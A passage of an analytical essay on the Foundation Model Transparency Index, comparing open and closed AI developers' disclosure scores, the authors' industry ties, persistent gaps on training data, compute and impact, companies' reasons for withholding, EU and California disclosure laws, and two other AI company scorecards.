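The critics thought that the Index was biased against open models, and that open developers came out ahead in 2023 only because they were in fact so much more transparent. The three open developers averaged 51.3 that year, and the seven closed ones averaged 30.9. The open developers' lead has since become much less clear.

| Edition | Median, open | Median, closed | Difference |
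|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 53 | 34 | +19 |
| 2024 | 59 | 53.5 | +5.5 |
| 2025 | 32 | 37 | −5 |

Open developers still average higher than closed ones in 2025, at 50.0 against 34.9, but much of that lead comes from IBM. Excluding IBM lowers the open average to 38.8, while excluding Writer, the highest-scoring closed developer, lowers the closed average to 29.6. Wan and colleagues conclude that openness is associated with transparency but does not guarantee it.

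Even that may overstate the effect of openness. IBM and AI21 Labs are the only open developers with high scores in 2025, and both had closed flagships in 2024. They scored 64 and 75 that year, more than every open developer except BigCode, so they were already unusually transparent before they switched. The other three open developers in 2025, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, average 29.7, below the closed average. Mistral switched from open to closed, but it also stopped writing its own report, so its lower score is weak evidence about the effect of openness.

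Wan and colleagues also write that the lowest scorer in every edition had a closed flagship model, but the lowest scorer in 2024 was Adept, whose model anyone could download.

### Transparent to whom?

The critics argued that transparency matters because it enables things like accountability, and that a total score obscures this. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) make a related argument about company reporting in general. Sam Wallace works at Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that has drafted its own disclosure recommendations, and Dunstan Allison-Hope is a consultant whose clients include Partnership on AI.

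They want companies to first consider who will read a report and what those readers have to decide. Investors need to know about financial risks, governments about effects on society, and researchers about safety. Benchmark results may help a researcher or a customer but mean little to most investors. No single report can satisfy all these readers, some of whom care about the model and others about the company behind it.

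A researcher would care most about the subdomains where BLOOM-Z leads, while a business choosing a hosted service might care more about usage policy and risks, where GPT-4 leads. The total score weights all indicators equally, which doesn't suit either reader especially well. The subdomain scores are more useful, and anyone can reweight the published indicators.

But Allison-Hope and Wallace also want standard topics and formats, so that readers can compare companies and follow them over time. A fixed list of indicators suits these comparisons well, and reports tailored to each audience would make them harder.

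### The authors' ties to the industry

Wan and colleagues disclose that Stanford's CRFM and HAI, which house the Index, have relationships with many of the companies it scores, including partnerships with Google and IBM. They state that these relationships did not affect the research or the scores. The IBM partnership is relevant because the company received a record score in 2025.

Several authors have personal ties beyond those described for the first edition:

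- Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025. The paper says that the team had finalized the scores by then, that he did no further work on the project, and that Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions.
- Shayne Longpre returned to Google as an intern in 2024. He also worked on projects affiliated with BigCode in 2023, the year before StarCoder came first.
- Percy Liang was a consultant to Microsoft until May 2023.
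- Bommasani helped write the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign as a way to comply with the AI Act. The 2025 paper compares the scores of companies that signed it with those that did not.

None of this shows that anyone favored a company, and readers can check the published answers and justifications. An outside scorer would be a stronger safeguard. Bommasani and colleagues raised that possibility in 2024, but in 2025 team members again assigned all the scores.

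## What companies still withhold, and what laws and other scorecards ask of them

In 2025, companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models. Training data, computing and impact were already weak points in 2023, so these gaps have persisted even though nearly all the questions have changed.

| Topic, 2025 edition | Indicators | Average, all 13 companies | Average without IBM and Writer |
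|---|---|---|---|
| Data properties | 5 | 15% | 5% |
| Usage data | 5 | 25% | 13% |
| Compute | 9 | 26% | 12% |
| Impact | 7 | 29% | 18% |
| Data acquisition | 12 | 31% | 22% |

The right-hand column, calculated from the published topic scores, shows how much two companies lift the averages. Data properties are five basic facts about the training data, such as its size and mix of languages, and eight companies disclosed none of them. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although the press has widely reported licensing deals between AI companies and publishers.

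Nine companies named their compute provider, which is easy for a firm that trains on its own machines. On the other compute disclosures, the 11 companies other than IBM and Writer earned only five of the 88 available points, and DeepSeek earned three of those five. Wan and colleagues add that the developers of the models thought to have used the most computing power say the least about it.

The public knows less about usage than the scores suggest. Writer earned all five points and IBM earned four, but both explained that they lack information from the businesses that run their models, and the 2025 rules give credit for explaining such a gap. No company published detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model. Anthropic has published an analysis of how people use its model Claude, based on a million conversations.

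Twelve of the 13 companies published test results for their models' capabilities. None disclosed train-test overlap, which is how much of the test material was also in the model's training data. A model that has seen the questions and answers can score well by recalling them, so readers can't tell how much of a good result reflects ability. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts outsiders would need to rerun the tests.

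Ten companies disclosed nothing about the environmental impact of building their models. IBM and Writer reported their energy and water use. Meta reported that training Llama 4 emitted 1,999 tons of greenhouse gases, or zero after counting the clean energy it buys to match its electricity use. Some companies instead publish the footprint of an average prompt, which can't be converted into a total without the number of prompts. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), which compares developers' reporting with outside evaluations, found that developers' reporting on environmental impact had declined over time.

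Only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost to build. IBM reported $10 million for Granite 3 8B, a small model with eight billion parameters: $4 million for processing data and $2 million each for finding good training settings, the final pre-training run, and later refinement. Writer reported $7–8 million, including about $6 million for compute and $1.5 million for research and development.

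### Why companies hold back

Google gave the fullest explanation. It acknowledged that it makes no public disclosure on 30 of the 100 indicators, and for some of them it gave specific reasons:

- Attackers who knew the training sources could plant harmful material in them, known as data poisoning.
- Details of compute and architecture could reveal trade secrets and help outsiders reverse-engineer the model.
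- The industry has no standard method for reporting environmental impact.
- The total cost of a model is highly confidential business information.
- Some effects and distribution channels are hard to measure.

Google argues that competitors may learn little from training compute (the number of operations used in training) alone, but could learn how the company works by combining it with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the training data. Google adds that "bad actors" could combine the same details to find security weaknesses.

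This is a reasonable argument for withholding some of these figures, but a weaker one for withholding all of them. Google also keeps its model's size and architecture secret, so publishing the compute figure would still leave competitors without much of the combination it describes. Meta, a direct competitor, disclosed that pre-training for Llama 4 took 7.38 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Such a chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 25–40% of that:

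7.38 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × (0.25 to 0.4) ≈ 0.7 to 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

Anyone can therefore estimate Meta's training compute fairly closely. Meta gives its model away, however, so it may have less to lose.

The security argument also applies to fewer disclosures than it seems to. Eight companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their models' parameters from theft, where one might expect the most secrecy. The risk of data poisoning is a good reason not to list websites that outsiders can edit, but it doesn't explain why a company would withhold the size of its training data or the mix of languages.

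Google has a point about environmental standards. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) also found that providers report environmental impacts in different ways and called standards crucial. But Google trains on its own hardware, so it should be able to measure its energy use and publish the figure with the method, as the 2024 proposal for standard transparency reports recommended.

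Other companies explained less. Anthropic repeated for 27 indicators that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Amazon acknowledged that it publicly disclosed nothing on 33 indicators.

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies also withhold information to reduce the risk of being sued. Naming training sources can help copyright holders sue, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit brought by authors. Publishing evidence of a model's risks could likewise help people sue over harm they say it caused. Only four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release.

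IBM and Writer disclose their costs and compute, but their disclosures are limited evidence of what Google or OpenAI could disclose, because IBM's and Writer's models are smaller and neither company is competing to build the most capable one. Their customers also care about transparency. IBM advertises its trustworthiness to business buyers, who may take on a model's legal risks when they buy it. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 in 2025, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers and 22.5 for the two that Wan and colleagues class as consumer companies.

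Interviews in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* also suggest that developers often gave disclosure a low priority unless it helped them sell a product or comply with regulation. If so, the remaining gaps are unlikely to close without legal requirements.

### Did the Index shape the law?

Wan and colleagues write that the 2023 Index "was incorporated into major AI policy efforts". They name the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress, but cite no document showing that the Index influenced either one.

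The dates don't fit well with the claim that the Index influenced the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament adopted its version of the Act in June 2023, four months before the Index's first edition. That draft required developers to document their computing power and training time and to publish a summary of copyrighted training data. Some of the researchers who later worked on the Index graded companies against the draft the same month, so the draft may well have influenced the Index. The Index could still have affected the final negotiations, which ended that December, but covering the same topics as the Act doesn't show that it did.

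The 2023 indicators and the final Act also differ in who receives the information. The indicators on compute and energy gave points only for published figures. Annex XI of the Act covers the same two subjects, but developers put the information in technical documentation that they give to the EU's AI Office on request, so a company could comply fully and still earn no points for either indicator. The Act is closer to the indicator on data sources, because Article 53 requires a public summary of the content used for training.

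The timing of the US bill fits better, since Representatives Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer introduced it in December 2023, two months after the Index came out. It would have required the Federal Trade Commission to set disclosure standards on subjects such as training data and computing power. By then, though, others had been asking for the same information, including the European Parliament. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

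There is better evidence of influence through the people who worked on the Index. Rishi Bommasani, one of the 13 people who wrote the EU's Code of Practice, is also the first-named author of the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), to which three other Index authors, Percy Liang, Alexander Wan and Daniel Zhang, contributed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) traces to that report the approach of California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), under which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. Similar laws followed in New York and Illinois. This connects members of the Index team to legislation, but it doesn't show that lawmakers copied any indicator.

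By 2025, the law was influencing the Index. Wan and colleagues aligned their new data indicators with the categories in the AI Office's template for training-data summaries.

### What the EU and California rules cover

The EU summary and California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) address the gap in what companies disclose about training data. SB 53 is mainly about catastrophic risks from the most powerful models.

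| Information | EU AI Act | California |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data sources | Public summary | Public summary (AB 2013) |
| Size of training data | Public, in broad ranges | Public, in general ranges (AB 2013) |
| Training compute and energy | To the AI Office on request | No requirement in either law |
| Amount of use and number of users | No general public requirement | No requirement in either law |
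| Severe risks | Mostly to the AI Office | Public safety framework and risk summaries; serious incidents to the state (SB 53) |

Even on data, the rules require less than the Index does. The 2025 indicators call for the names of a company's five largest sources of licensed data and details of what it paid. In the EU template, a company states whether it has licensing agreements and what type of content they cover, but need not name the licensors. AB 2013 requires only a "high-level summary", although its list of topics includes whether the data is copyrighted, licensed or synthetic. None of these rules specifically requires a company to publish its train-test overlap or the cost of its model.

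The Code of Practice leaves most of this unchanged. It encourages signatories to consider publishing what they document for regulators, but under the AI Act it cannot require them to. In the 2025 edition, the eight companies that had signed at least part of the Code averaged 11.2 points more than the other five, but without IBM the gap is about four points. The Code also came out midway through the scoring, so it can hardly have caused the difference. Wan and colleagues do see its influence on content, since Google added harmful manipulation, a risk named in the Code, to its safety framework.

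The summaries may take time to change the scores. The EU's obligations took effect in August 2025, and regulators could impose penalties a year later, but models already on the market, including all 13 flagships in the 2025 edition, have until August 2027 to comply. AB 2013 took effect in January 2026 and also covers systems released since 2022. Wan and colleagues expect the EU summaries to raise future scores, but this can't be tested yet because there is no 2026 edition.

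Safety frameworks, which explain how companies will manage severe risks, have become more common. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated theirs as US and EU deadlines approached. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had published none. Mistral has signed the EU Code in full, so it may have given the AI Office material that the public can't see. The published frameworks rarely include measurable thresholds, so outsiders can't easily check whether a company is following its framework.

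Partnership on AI sees a wider problem, which is that recent legislation and voluntary commitments increasingly direct companies to disclose information privately instead of publicly. Private disclosure may be right for some details, such as exploitable security flaws, but it does little for customers, researchers or people harmed by a model, who have no access to a regulator's files.

### How two other scorecards compare

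The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades companies on safety. Partnership on AI looks at what companies reveal about their models' effects after release. Several of the companies it assesses helped found the organization in 2016.

| | Transparency Index, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Partnership on AI, April 2026 |
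|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Public disclosure | Safety practices, conduct and disclosure | Public information on impacts |
| Developers | 13 | 9 | 13 |
| Criteria | 100 yes-or-no indicators | 37 indicators in six areas | 19 processes in four practices |
| Evidence | Company-written and team-written reports | Public material and a company survey | More than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports |
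| Who decides | The research team | Seven outside experts | Its own two authors |
| Anthropic's result | 46 of 100, fourth place | C+ (2.66 of 4.3), first place | No individual rating in the summary |

Anthropic's two results differ partly because the indexes cover different things. It got the highest information-sharing grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, a B+, and the reviewers praised it for publishing its system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model) and its descriptions of how its models should behave. The Transparency Index also gave it full marks for disclosing its policy on model behavior. But it earned only three of that index's 34 upstream points, which cover areas such as training data, compute and energy that the safety index's ten information-sharing indicators leave out.

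Some of those ten indicators have little to do with transparency. One is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and another is whether it answered the institute's own survey. Anthropic and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) both answered the survey, though neither had written a report for the 2025 Index.

Eight companies appear in both indexes, and their overall rankings are fairly similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.79 (1 would mean the same order). DeepSeek's rank differs most, at fourth of the eight on transparency and seventh on safety. It releases its model's parameters and disclosed more about compute than any other company except IBM and Writer, but it has not published a safety framework.

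The safety index's reviewers also judge companies' conduct. They criticized Anthropic for weakening its promise to pause development and for its military work. They considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that barred criticism of the company. The corresponding indicator in the Transparency Index measures only whether a company discloses a policy for protecting whistleblowers.

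The Future of Life Institute gets a fuller picture by judging companies' conduct, but its grades are harder to check. Reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. A reader can trace Anthropic's 46 points on the Transparency Index to 46 indicators, each with a published justification, but can't break down its B+ from the institute. The institute also concedes that it often can't tell whether a company has poor safety practices or simply says little about them.

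Partnership on AI's list of developers, given by Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, includes Cohere, Microsoft and Stability AI, none of which took part in the 2025 Index. It rates "practice leaders" and the rest of the field as two groups. The leaders made significant progress in sharing usage information between 2025 and 2026, and moderate progress in reporting incidents, sharing user feedback and supporting research on social effects. Progress elsewhere was limited or moderate. (The summary gives both ratings for the rest of the field on usage information.)

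These ratings measure change, so usage data can show significant progress even though its average score in the 2025 Index was low. Partnership on AI found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs. Providers also report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse and of serious incidents remains unknown.
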